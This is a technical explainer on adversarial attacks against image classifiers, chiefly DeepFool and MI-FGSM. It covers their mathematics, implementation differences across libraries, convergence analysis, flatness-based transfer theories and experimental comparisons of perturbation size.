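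Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' paper describes applying the factor to the final perturbation. In their code, available in a copy of their repository under the GitHub account CausalLearning, both the MATLAB and Python versions instead multiply the sum of the moves by 1.02 before every label test. This lets the loop end in cases like x² − 2, so the documentation calls the overshoot a termination criterion.

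The Python version differs from the published algorithm in two further ways. It adds 0.0001 to the length of each move for numerical stability. It also computes the next scores and gradients at the stretched image but adds the resulting move to the unstretched sum, so later moves can correct for part of the stretching. On x² − 2, this version takes three steps instead of two and ends with a total change of 0.5859, which is 0.02% above the minimum.

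CleverHans, a widely used library of attacks, tests the label without stretching the change, then multiplies the change by 1.02 once, after the loop. To avoid stalling, it adds 0.00001 to the score gap at each step. Ignoring its clipping of pixel values, it would also cross the boundary of x² − 2 at the third step, and the final multiplication would bring the total change to 0.5975, 2% above the minimum. These differences are small, but they are a reason not to give much weight to a gap of one or two percent between DeepFool results from different libraries.

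### Choosing among many classes

Let k₀ be the class that the network predicts for the original image. At the current image xᵢ, DeepFool computes two quantities for every other class k:

- the score gap, Δₖ = f_k₀(xᵢ) − fₖ(xᵢ), which is how far class k trails the original class;
- the gradient difference, wₖ = ∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇f_k₀(xᵢ), which is the direction in which the gap closes fastest.

According to the linear approximation, moving a distance d along wₖ reduces the gap by d · ‖wₖ‖₂. The distance to the boundary with class k is therefore Δₖ / ‖wₖ‖₂. DeepFool picks the class l with the smallest distance and projects onto that boundary:

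rᵢ = Δₗ · wₗ / ‖wₗ‖₂²

The nearest boundary need not belong to the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score. Suppose that a network gives an image a logit of 10 for "cat", 9 for "lynx" and 8 for "teapot":

| Class | Score gap | Norm of the gradient difference | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Teapot | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

The teapot score is further behind, but its gap closes four times as fast, so DeepFool moves toward "teapot". If the linear approximation holds, the label changes to "teapot", because a move of length 0.5 can reduce the gap for "lynx" by at most 0.5, which is not enough to close it.

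I-FGSM would treat this image differently. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss can be written as

∇J = Σ pₖ · (∇fₖ − ∇f_y)

where the sum runs over all the wrong classes and pₖ is the probability of class k. It is a mixture of the directions toward every wrong class, weighted by probability. If these three classes are the only ones, "lynx" has a weight of 0.24 and "teapot" a weight of 0.09. I-FGSM takes the signs of this mixture, while DeepFool follows the direction toward one class alone.

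For a linear classifier, the multi-class step is exact, as in the two-class case. The inputs that receive a given label form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and each side is a boundary with one other class. The shortest path from an input out of this region is perpendicular to the nearest side.

A deep network's decision regions have curved boundaries, so DeepFool recomputes the gradients at every step and uses them to approximate the region around the current image with a new polyhedron. The nearest class can change between steps, so the final perturbation may combine moves toward different classes. Each move is the shortest from the current image to the polyhedron's boundary, but the sum of the moves may not be the shortest path from the original image to another class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the method as greedy and say it is not guaranteed to find the smallest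 perturbation.

### Why the scores should be logits

The documentation in the CausalLearning copy tells users to remove the network's final softmax layer "to prevent numerical instabilities". Removing the layer also helps because, although softmax does not move the decision boundary, it flattens the scores when the network is confident. This ruins the linear approximation even with perfect arithmetic.

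In the two-input example, the two logits differ by 5 at the starting point, and the distance estimated from them is exactly 1. The two probabilities differ by 0.987, and the gradient of that difference has a length of only 0.066, so dividing the first number by the second gives an estimated distance of 14.8. A single step computed from probabilities would change the label, but the perturbation would be almost fifteen times longer than necessary. Mickisch and colleagues describe DeepFool's formula in terms of class probabilities, so anyone implementing the attack from their description should use logits instead.

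Using logits also makes DeepFool insensitive to the scale of a network's scores. If every logit is a million times larger, the score gaps and gradient differences grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The cross-entropy gradient can shrink until the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves I-FGSM and PGD with no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, showed this on a published defence for CIFAR-10. With a budget of 8/255, the network had a robust accuracy of 90.2% under PGD. After they divided the logits by a million, which changes no prediction, the same attack reduced it to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with a larger step size. Their attack, FAB, which like DeepFool projects onto boundaries between logits, reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling. They did not include DeepFool in the test, but its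 steps are independent of the logits' scale for the same reason as FAB's.

### Other norms

The shortest route to a boundary depends on how one measures length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a general version for the ℓp norm, (Σ |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), which includes the ℓ2 norm as the case p = 2. With q = p/(p − 1), the distance to the boundary with class k becomes

Δₖ / ‖wₖ‖_q

and the step toward the nearest class l becomes

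rᵢ = (Δₗ / ‖wₗ‖_q^q) · |wₗ|^(q−1) · sign(wₗ)

with the last two factors computed separately for each pixel value. For p = 2, q is also 2 and the formula reduces to the ordinary projection. As p goes to infinity, q goes to 1, which gives the ℓ∞ version:

rᵢ = (Δₗ / ‖wₗ‖₁) · sign(wₗ)

Every pixel value now changes by the same amount, as in FGSM. At the other extreme, p = 1, the cheapest route changes only the pixel value with the largest derivative. The running example has a different shortest perturbation under each of the three norms:

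| Version | Perturbation | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0, −1.25) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.714, −0.714) | 1.43 | 1.01 | 0.714 |

Each version has the smallest value in its own column. FGSM with ε = 5/7 produces the same perturbation as the ℓ∞ version. For a linear two-class classifier, ℓ∞ DeepFool is therefore FGSM with the smallest sufficient ε worked out in advance. On a network with many classes, the two can differ even at the first step, because DeepFool uses the signs of one gradient difference and FGSM uses the signs of the whole mixture of gradient differences.

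The choice of norm can also change which class is nearest. Suppose class A has a score gap of 1 and a gradient difference of (1, 0), while class B has a gap of 1.2 and a gradient difference of (0.8, 0.8). In the ℓ2 norm, A is at distance 1 and B at 1.06, so DeepFool moves toward A. In the ℓ∞ norm, A is still at distance 1 but B is at 0.75, so DeepFool moves toward B. B is closer in this norm because changing both coordinates by the same amount gives a perturbation no larger than changing only one.

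DeepFool implementations differ in which norms they support and use by default. The MATLAB code lets the user choose the norm and defaults to ℓ2, while the Python code and CleverHans support only ℓ2. ARES defaults to ℓ∞, according to thu-ml's *Source code for ares.attack.deepfool*. Two people who run DeepFool with default settings may therefore measure different distances.

### The cost of one gradient per class

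I-FGSM needs one gradient per step, while DeepFool needs the gradient of every class's logit, which means 1,000 gradients per step on ImageNet. For a 299 × 299 image, these gradients contain about 268 million numbers and take up more than a gigabyte at the usual four bytes per number. Croce and Hein note that FAB's memory use also grows with the number of classes.

The original DeepFool code avoids most of this computation by considering only the ten highest-scoring classes (the original class and nine rivals), though users can raise this number. At each step, the Python version runs one backward pass for each of the ten classes. An image that takes three steps therefore needs thirty backward passes, while I-FGSM with the usual ten steps needs ten.

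The shortlist can miss the nearest boundary. The class ranked eleventh may score far below the original class and still have the closest one, if its gradient difference is large enough. DeepFool then moves toward a more distant boundary and probably returns a larger perturbation than the full algorithm would. The CausalLearning copy shows that the code ranks the classes once, on the original image, and keeps the same ten throughout. CleverHans also uses ten by default but ranks the classes again at every step. In both, the label test covers all classes, so the loop also ends if a class outside the shortlist becomes the top prediction.

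Croce and Hein reduced the computation in FAB by fixing one rival class in advance and projecting only onto its boundary. This requires a single gradient difference however many classes there are, and any wrong label still counts as a success. They report that this version, applied to the ten most likely classes, almost always produced a lower robust accuracy than ordinary FAB on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although ordinary FAB was almost always better on MNIST. FAB differs from DeepFool in several other ways, but the result suggests that choosing the nearest class again at each step does not always justify computing the extra gradients.

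### Pixel limits and units

The published algorithm does not keep pixel values within the valid range, so a projection may push a white pixel above the maximum. The authors' Python function does not clip the image, and their demonstration script clips only when it converts the result into a picture. CleverHans clips after every step.

Clipping can leave the image short of the boundary. Suppose x₂ in the running example cannot fall below 0.5. The projection leads to (1.4, 0.2), and clipping moves this to (1.4, 0.5), where f is 1.2 instead of 0. The next step reduces f to 0.77 and the one after that to 0.49, so DeepFool now needs many steps on a linear classifier, where it would otherwise need one. The steps approach (1, 0.5), the nearest boundary point within the limits. FAB can find such a point in one step because it accounts for the limits when it computes the projection.

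DeepFool measures its perturbation in the same units as the image that the user supplies. The Python demonstration first subtracts the average colour and divides by the standard deviation, as most ImageNet networks expect. The standard deviation is about 0.23 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a perturbation of length 1 in the demonstration corresponds to about 0.23 on that scale.

### How DeepFool differs from I-FGSM

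DeepFool and I-FGSM both repeatedly compute gradients and move the image, but only I-FGSM requires the attacker to choose ε. On f(x) = x² − 2 from x = 2, I-FGSM with ε = 0.5 ends at 1.5 and fails. With ε = 1 and ten steps of 0.1, it crosses the boundary at the sixth step and continues to x = 1. DeepFool finds a change of about 0.59 without needing ε.

Because DeepFool has no ε, it is convenient for measuring robustness. After one run per image, a tester can count how many perturbations are shorter than any given budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each budget. Croce and Hein make this argument for FAB. The drawback is that an attacker cannot limit DeepFool to a strict budget. If the perturbation is too long, the attack fails for that image, even if a more thorough search within the budget would have succeeded.

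I-FGSM's step length α is fixed, while DeepFool's depends on the score gap and the gradient. DeepFool's steps tend to be long far from the boundary and shrink as the gap closes, as in the sequence 0.5, 0.083, 0.0025 above. The attacker therefore doesn't have to tune a step length. However, each step relies on the linear approximation over the whole estimated distance, whereas I-FGSM relies on it only over a distance α. If the gradient near the image is misleadingly small, a single DeepFool step can go much too far.

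DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, while I-FGSM uses all its steps. Stopping early keeps the perturbation small but probably makes the image less likely to fool a second network. DeepFool may also reach its step limit, 50 in the Python code and 100 in MATLAB, without changing the label. Mickisch and colleagues handled these failures by adding random noise to the image and rerunning the attack until it succeeded.

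I-FGSM normally raises the loss for the true class, while DeepFool perturbs the image to change the network's current prediction. If the network already misclassifies the image, DeepFool may change the wrong label to the right one. ARES avoids this by returning misclassified images unchanged.

The original DeepFool has no targeted form. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) states that attackers cannot use it to obtain a chosen label, and the ARES code raises an error if a user requests this. DeepFool is untargeted because it always moves toward the nearest class, but its projection formula works for any class. An attacker could therefore fix l as the desired class and continue until the network predicts it. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe a targeted variant of their own extension of DeepFool.

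## What mathematical analysis shows about the two attacks

### FGSM and DeepFool on a linear classifier

On a linear classifier f(x) = w · x + b, FGSM first reaches the boundary at ε = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁, where it produces the same perturbation as the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool. MI-FGSM has no advantage over FGSM here because the gradient has the same direction everywhere.

If no weight is exactly zero, FGSM changes all N pixel values by the same amount, and its perturbation has an ℓ2 length of √N · |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁. The shortest perturbation, which ordinary DeepFool finds, has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. FGSM's is longer by the factor

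√N · ‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₁

In the running example this is √2 · 5/7, or 1.01. In general it lies between 1 and √N, depending on how unequal the weights are:

| Weights | Ratio | Ratio for a 299 × 299 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| All the same size | 1 | 1 |
| Normally distributed around zero | √(π/2) | 1.25 |
| 1% equally large, the rest close to zero | 10 | 10 |
| 100 equally large, the rest close to zero | √(N/100) | 52 |
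| One large, the rest close to zero | √N | 518 |

The ratio grows with √N only if the number of influential pixel values stays fixed as the image gets larger. If a fixed share of the values is influential, the ratio stays constant.

DeepFool's ℓ2 perturbation is also larger than necessary in the ℓ∞ norm, by a factor of ‖w‖∞‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂², where ‖w‖∞ is the largest absolute weight. This factor is 1.12 in the running example and about 3.8 for normally distributed weights in an image of this size. With normally distributed weights, FGSM's perturbation exceeds the minimum ℓ2 size by a smaller factor than DeepFool's exceeds the minimum ℓ∞ size. Part of any measured gap between the two attacks therefore comes from the norm, and would appear even if each attack found the smallest perturbation in its own norm.

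### DeepFool and Newton's method

DeepFool's repeated linearisation is a form of Newton's method. Because there is one equation and N unknowns, the linear approximation has many solutions, which form a flat surface, and DeepFool takes the one closest to the current image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify this as the normal flow method, a known variant of Newton's method for systems with more unknowns than equations.

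DeepFool's link to Newton's method explains why it needs so few steps. Close to a solution, the error after a Newton step is roughly proportional to the square of the error before it. DeepFool also shares a known weakness of Newton's method, which is that a step taken far from a solution can land even further away.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give a condition meant to rule this out. They consider a two-class classifier and a ball of radius R (ε in their notation) that is centered on the image and contains a point of the boundary. They assume that, within the ball, the gradient has length at least ζ and changes by at most β per unit of distance. If R < (ζ/β)², their proposition guarantees that repeated DeepFool steps converge to a point on the boundary.

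The condition cannot be right as printed, because it compares a radius with an area. ζ is a change in score per unit of distance and β is a change in score per unit of distance squared, so ζ/β is a distance and (ζ/β)² is an area. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on the units. Rescaling pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 makes it 255 times easier to satisfy, although DeepFool takes the same path.

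A one-variable classifier provides a counterexample. Let f(x) = arctan(x/100), with the boundary at 0, and start from x = 150 with R = 160. Then ζ is about 0.00094 and β about 0.000065, so (ζ/β)² is about 211 and the condition holds. Yet the steps lead to −169, 232 and −511, each further from the boundary than the last. The actual algorithm would stop at −169 because the label has changed, but it would have moved the input by 319 when 150 was enough. Dividing all the inputs by 100 gives the same path on a smaller scale, but R is then 1.6 and (ζ/β)² is 0.021, so the condition fails.

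The error enters in the appendix. The proof correctly reaches the inequality

sₙ₊₁ ≤ (β / 2ζ) · sₙ²

where sₙ is the length of the nth step. The next line replaces this with a bound that shrinks each step by the factor Rβ²/ζ², which does not follow. The proof then finishes by assuming that Rβ/ζ² is below 1, which is a different condition and also has the wrong units.

The squared inequality is enough to repair the result, because it makes the steps shrink toward zero whenever the first one is shorter than 2ζ/β. If the boundary is within ζ/β of the image, the first step is at most 1.5ζ/β, and DeepFool converges as long as the gradient bounds hold within 3.5ζ/β of the image. The distance to the boundary must therefore be small compared with ζ/β, without the square, which means that the gradient must not change much, relative to its own size, on the way to the boundary.

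Even the repaired result does not strictly cover most image classifiers. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their gradients jump between regions and no finite β exists. The result also assumes a single boundary, but DeepFool on ImageNet may aim at a different class at each step.

### Why reaching the boundary is not enough

The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has two properties, which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use to assess DeepFool:

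- it ends on the boundary;
- it is perpendicular to the boundary at that point.

The shortest perturbation that reaches a smooth boundary must meet it at a right angle, because otherwise sliding the end point along the boundary toward the original image would shorten the perturbation. The total perturbation r must therefore be parallel to the gradient at its end point, ∇f(x + r).

DeepFool's perturbation is a sum of moves, each parallel to the gradient at the point where that move began. The moves become tiny as DeepFool converges to the boundary, so the first moves largely determine the perturbation's direction, and no later move corrects them. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that their convergence result does not concern the perturbation's angle.

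The classifier f(x) = x₁² + x₂ shows how far apart the two properties can be. Its boundary is a parabola. Starting from (1, 1), DeepFool moves as follows:

| Step | Position | f | Gradient | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 1) | (−0.80, −0.40) |
| 2 | (0.20, 0.60) | 0.64 | (0.40, 1) | (−0.22, −0.55) |
| 3 | (−0.02, 0.05) | 0.05 | (−0.04, 1) | (0.00, −0.05) |

DeepFool arrives at about (−0.02, 0.00), where f is almost zero. The total perturbation has length 1.43 and is 48 degrees away from perpendicular to the boundary. The nearest boundary point is (0.31, −0.10), at a distance of 1.30, so the perturbation is 10% longer than necessary even before the overshoot. The first move went mostly to the left because the gradient at (1, 1) pointed that way, but the gradient near the boundary is almost vertical.

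SuperDeepFool, the extension of DeepFool by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, adds a step that projects the whole perturbation onto the gradient at its current end point. This brings the perturbation closer to perpendicular to the boundary but usually moves the image off the boundary, so DeepFool steps have to follow. In the example, one projection and another run of DeepFool steps reduce the perturbation's length from 1.43 to 1.35. Projecting repeatedly without DeepFool steps can fail because each projection multiplies the length by the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that the perturbation then either becomes parallel to the gradient or shrinks to zero.

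A perturbation with both properties may still not be the shortest. For example, from an off-centre point inside a circle, the straight lines to the circle's nearest and farthest points both meet the circle at right angles.

### What sign steps do to the perturbation

MI-FGSM aims for a high loss within a perturbation budget, so it has no target comparable to DeepFool's minimal perturbation. Analyzing the sign function explains more about MI-FGSM than analyzing momentum does.

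Each of the T steps raises or lowers a pixel value by ε/T. If a fraction p of the steps raise it, the total change is (2p − 1)ε, ignoring the limits of the valid range. For example, a value raised in seven of ten steps ends 0.4ε above where it started. The total change reaches +ε or −ε only if every step has the same sign.

Adding this up over all the pixel values gives an exact relation between steadiness and length:

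‖δ‖₂ = ε√N · √c

where c is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of steps, including each step with itself. If all the steps agree, c is 1 and the perturbation has the greatest ℓ2 length that the budget allows. If the signs were random, c would average 1/T, and ten steps would produce about 32% of that length. For a 299 × 299 image with ε = 16/255, the two lengths are about 32 and 10.

Dong and colleagues offered two possible reasons why momentum helps transfer, steadier step directions and a larger ℓ2 norm. For sign steps, the formula implies that the more the steps agree, averaged over all pairs, the larger the perturbation's ℓ2 norm. Measuring how steady the steps are therefore cannot determine whether momentum helps through a better direction or a larger change.

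The sign function also discards the gradient's size, which an optimiser would normally use to settle on a maximum. Near a smooth peak, ordinary gradient steps shrink with the gradient, but sign steps stay the same size. Suppose that the loss is −|x|, with its peak at 0, and that an attack starts at 0.5 with steps of 0.2. I-FGSM reaches 0.1 and then alternates between −0.1 and 0.1. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 does worse, swinging between 0.5 and −0.5 for as long as it runs. By the time it first passes the peak, it has accumulated three gradients pointing the same way, and it needs three opposite ones to cancel them.

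Smaller steps would cure this example but not every example. Take two pixel values and the loss

J = −2|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|

which has its maximum at (0, 0). From (1, 0), the gradient is (−3, 1), so I-FGSM lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by equal amounts. Once x₂ is the larger value, the gradient becomes (1, −3) and the attack does the reverse. The sum x₁ + x₂ stays at 1 however small the steps are, and the loss never rises above −1, although the maximum is 0. Ordinary gradient steps would reduce the sum every time.

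These are failures to maximise the surrogate's loss. They would matter for transfer only if a higher loss on the surrogate also meant a higher loss on the victim, and I-FGSM's results suggest that it often does not.

### Replacing the sign with an adaptive matrix

Tao and colleagues set out to restore convergence. They start from the observation that taking a sign is the same as dividing a number by its own absolute value. MI-FGSM thus divides each entry of the accumulated gradient by its current size. Their attack, AdaMI, divides it by a running estimate of its size over several steps:

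vₜ₊₁ = β · vₜ + (1 − β) · gₜ₊₁²

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + αₜ · gₜ₊₁ / √vₜ₊₁)

Here the operations apply to each pixel value separately, and Π projects the result back into the budget and the valid range. The weight β is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the β above. A tiny constant added to v prevents division by zero. The "adaptive matrix" is the diagonal matrix that holds the values of v. When a pixel's accumulated gradient becomes small compared with its recent values, AdaMI moves that pixel by less than a full step. With β = 0 and a constant step size, AdaMI reduces to MI-FGSM.

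Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges if the loss is concave (curving downward everywhere, like a dome) and its gradients are bounded. The step size must shrink as αₜ = α/√t, and the decay factor must also fall over time. Under these conditions, the gap between the maximum loss and the loss at the average of all the images visited shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. With this step size schedule, the attacker does not need to choose T in advance.

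The concavity assumption is the weak point. Tao and colleagues defend it by arguing that the budget is small and that a successful attack raises the loss. But a loss can rise without being concave, and the cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier is convex. The loss is also convex inside each region of a piecewise linear network, such as the ResNet-34 surrogate used in most of their experiments, because the logits there are linear functions of the image. Within such a region, the loss can be concave only if it is constant.

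The theorem also differs from the attack in two smaller ways. It concerns the average image, while AdaMI returns the last one. The guarantee also depends on the decay factor declining, but with the paper's setting the factor falls by less than 1% over ten steps, so the experiments provide little evidence about the guarantee.

Their measurements show a modest gain. They attacked ResNet-34 with 1,000 ImageNet images, ε = 8/255 and ten steps, then tried the images on other networks:

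| Victim model | MI-FGSM | AdaMI |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 36.8% | 38.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.4% | 24.6% |
| ViT-S (a vision transformer) | 17.4% | 19.1% |
| Swin-T (a vision transformer) | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0, adversarially trained | 22.9% | 25.1% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 15.1% | 15.5% |

The paper also reports a rise from 47.2% to 51.5% on DenseNet-121, but another table gives the same two numbers for VGG-16, so one pair is probably a copying error.

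AdaMI also distorted the images somewhat more. Its Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when two sets of images have more similar statistics, was 34.6, compared with 30.3 for MI-FGSM. The larger distortion may explain some of AdaMI's extra transfer.

Convergence probably does not explain the gain. Tao and colleagues also tested a variant that computes v from the current gradients instead of the accumulated ones, a change they state does not affect convergence. The variant did worse than MI-FGSM on four of the seven victim models. Momentum made a much bigger difference in the same test, raising the success rate on Inception v3 from 20.6% with I-FGSM to 36.8%, even though it has no convergence guarantee.

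### Flat regions of the loss

*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) takes a different theoretical approach. It argues that adversarial images transfer well when they lie at a flat maximum of the loss, where the loss stays high for all images nearby. A slight change to the network shifts its loss surface, so an image on a narrow peak may stop being adversarial, while one on a broad plateau remains so.

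In a simple model, the victim's loss is the surrogate's loss shifted by a small amount s. An image at a smooth peak of the surrogate's loss then has a loss on the victim about ½ · sᵀAs below the peak, where A is the matrix of downward curvatures. Halving the curvature halves this drop. Two real networks differ by much more than a shift, though, and it is hard to determine how much more.

Their method, RAP, searches for the nearby point where the attack works worst and computes the gradient there. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, instead subtract a penalty for large gradients near the image. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the penalty raised the average success rate on seven victims by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and by 7.2 points for MI-FGSM. If momentum worked mainly by finding flat regions, the penalty would probably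 help MI-FGSM less than I-FGSM, but it helped MI-FGSM more. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory connecting flatness with transfer.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats the surrogate and victim models as draws from two probability distributions. It bounds an attack's expected failure on the victims by the sum of three terms: the attack's failure on the surrogates, the sharpness of the loss around the image, and the discrepancy between the two distributions. The paper adapts a theorem from learning theory that has n − 1 in a denominator, where n is the sample size, here the number of surrogates. The theorem therefore gives no bound for a single surrogate, which is the basic setting for MI-FGSM.

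*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) derives a similar bound more simply. The attack's failure on the victim is at most its failure on the surrogate plus the largest difference between the two models' losses near the image. This is true almost by definition and does not involve flatness. Flatness appears only in the paper's bound on the average over neighbouring images, which the attacker does not submit. In both papers, the attacker cannot calculate the difference between the models without knowing the victim, and this difference may outweigh the other terms. Lowering the bound also does not guarantee a better attack.

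*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) directly measured how steeply the surrogate's loss changed around adversarial examples from nine attacks, sampling 100 points around each example. On ResNet-50, steepness and transfer rate had a rank correlation of −0.90. MI-FGSM had the steepest surroundings (0.44) and the lowest transfer rate (58%), while the paper's own attack, NCS, had a steepness of 0.06 and a transfer rate of 94%. But RAP was almost as flat as NCS and reached only 80%, about the same as two attacks with surroundings more than five times as steep. Flatness is evidently not the only factor that affects transfer.

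This explains the advantage of later attacks over MI-FGSM better than it explains MI-FGSM's advantage over I-FGSM. RAP, the gradient penalty and NCS explicitly search for flat regions, while MI-FGSM's update does not use the loss at neighbouring points. Momentum could still favour flat regions indirectly, since an attack that swings back and forth by half a unit cannot settle on a peak much narrower than that. Qiu and colleagues did not test this, because I-FGSM was not among their nine attacks. Qin and colleagues plotted the loss around images from both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, but they did so to show that RAP made it flatter for each attack, not to compare the two.

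A fair test would compare the two attacks at the same loss. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) points out that an attack that reaches higher losses also tends to show larger absolute variation around its images, so raw measurements can make a weaker attack look flatter than it is.

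## Experiments on how small DeepFool's perturbations are

### The original comparison

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran DeepFool on six networks, two each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they divided the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation by that of the image, and averaged this ratio, ‖r‖₂/‖x‖₂, over the test images (for ImageNet, the validation images). They did the same for FGSM and, except on ImageNet, for the older minimum-norm method of Szegedy and colleagues.

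| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | Szegedy and colleagues | FGSM ÷ DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Fully connected network (MNIST) | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 3.5 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 | 5.2 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 | 4.3 |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – | 13 |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – | 25 |

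On a graphics card, DeepFool took 510 ms per image on CaffeNet and 800 ms on GoogLeNet, about ten times as long as FGSM (50 and 80 ms). DeepFool's main advantage over Szegedy and colleagues' method was speed. Its perturbations were only 4% to 23% smaller, but it took 1.1 seconds per image on Network in Network, where their method took more than 50.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote that a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than the image is enough to fool deep networks. In their ImageNet experiments, the average perturbation was larger, at about 1/370 of the image's norm for CaffeNet and 1/530 for GoogLeNet.

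### The ratio in grey levels

Both norms in the ratio cover the same number of pixel values, so their ratio equals the ratio of the root-mean-square (RMS) values. Multiplying it by the image's RMS pixel value gives the RMS change in grey levels, the steps of the 0–255 scale. If the RMS pixel value is 120, GoogLeNet's 0.0019 corresponds to about 0.23 grey levels. *Improved DeepFool* (Mikołajczyk, Duda and colleagues, 2025) lists means and standard deviations for ImageNet's colour channels that imply an RMS value of about 128, which gives 0.24 grey levels.

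FGSM's value of 0.047 corresponds to about 6 grey levels. Changing every pixel value by 16 levels, the full usual ℓ∞ budget, gives a perturbation with an RMS size of 16, nearly 70 times DeepFool's. Most of DeepFool's changes are too small to store in an ordinary image file, so rounding to whole levels may undo the attack.

The paper does not specify whether ‖x‖₂ is computed from the original pixel values or after subtracting the average colour, as in the DeepFool demonstration code. With the average subtracted, the RMS value of x is only about 58, so 0.0019 corresponds to 0.11 grey levels. The ratio between the two attacks is the same either way.

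### How fair the comparison was to FGSM

DeepFool computed a separate perturbation size for each image, while FGSM used one ε for each dataset. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the smallest ε at which the network misclassified 90% of the images, so most images received a larger perturbation than they needed. For example, if the smallest sufficient ε were exponentially distributed across images, the value that fools 90% of them would be 2.3 times the average.

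The inflation is probably worse on ImageNet, where increasing ε helps FGSM little. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, raising ε from 2 to 32 barely changed the error rate, so reaching a 90% error rate may require a much larger ε that fools only a few more images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that on some datasets, no ε fooled the network on every image.

The choice of norm also favoured DeepFool, because FGSM's perturbations are designed to be small in the ℓ∞ norm. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the comparison with the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool and divided the largest change by the largest pixel value:

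| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | FGSM ÷ DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| Fully connected network (MNIST) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 |

The gap between DeepFool and FGSM is narrower in the ℓ∞ norm than in the ℓ2 norm on all four networks, even though FGSM still had to use one ε per dataset. The paper has no ℓ∞ results for ImageNet.

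Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, made a fairer comparison on 250 ImageNet images. They used an attack library that Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, had designed around minimum perturbations. Its version of FGSM searches for the smallest sufficient ε for each image. Brendel and colleagues reported the median squared ℓ2 distance per pixel value, on a scale where the pixel range is 1. Taking square roots and multiplying by 255 gives median RMS changes in grey levels:

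| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| DeepFool | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| FGSM ÷ DeepFool | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

FGSM's perturbations were two to four times as long as DeepFool's, not 13 or 25 times. Even these ratios may be too high. *Gradient-based attacks*, the documentation for a later version of Foolbox, describes an FGSM search that tries 1,000 evenly spaced values of ε up to the full pixel range. The smallest is 0.255 grey levels, almost the same as FGSM's median on all three networks. If the earlier version used the same values, about half of the images or more changed label at the first ε, and a finer search would have found smaller perturbations.

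DeepFool's perturbations are therefore smaller in ℓ2 norm, but the original ImageNet figures exaggerate the advantage. The change in method may not explain the whole difference between the two papers' results, because the networks also differ and a median gives less weight than a mean to the few images that are hard to fool.

### Too long and at the wrong angle

DeepFool's perturbations are smaller than FGSM's but could still be far from the minimum size. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, one of whom co-invented DeepFool, tested whether its perturbations have the two properties that a shortest perturbation must have.

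To test the first property, ending on the boundary, they multiplied the perturbations of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by factors between 0.2 and 1 and tested the resulting images on a ResNet-18 network. A shortest perturbation stops working if it is shrunk at all, but DeepFool's mostly kept working until the factor fell to about 0.9. The deliberate 2% overshoot accounts for only a small part of this. DeepFool also stops at the first image with a new label, which may lie well past the boundary.

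A line search corrects this error by finding the point along the perturbation's direction where the label changes. It shortened DeepFool's perturbations by 15% to 19% on four CIFAR-10 networks, three of them adversarially trained.

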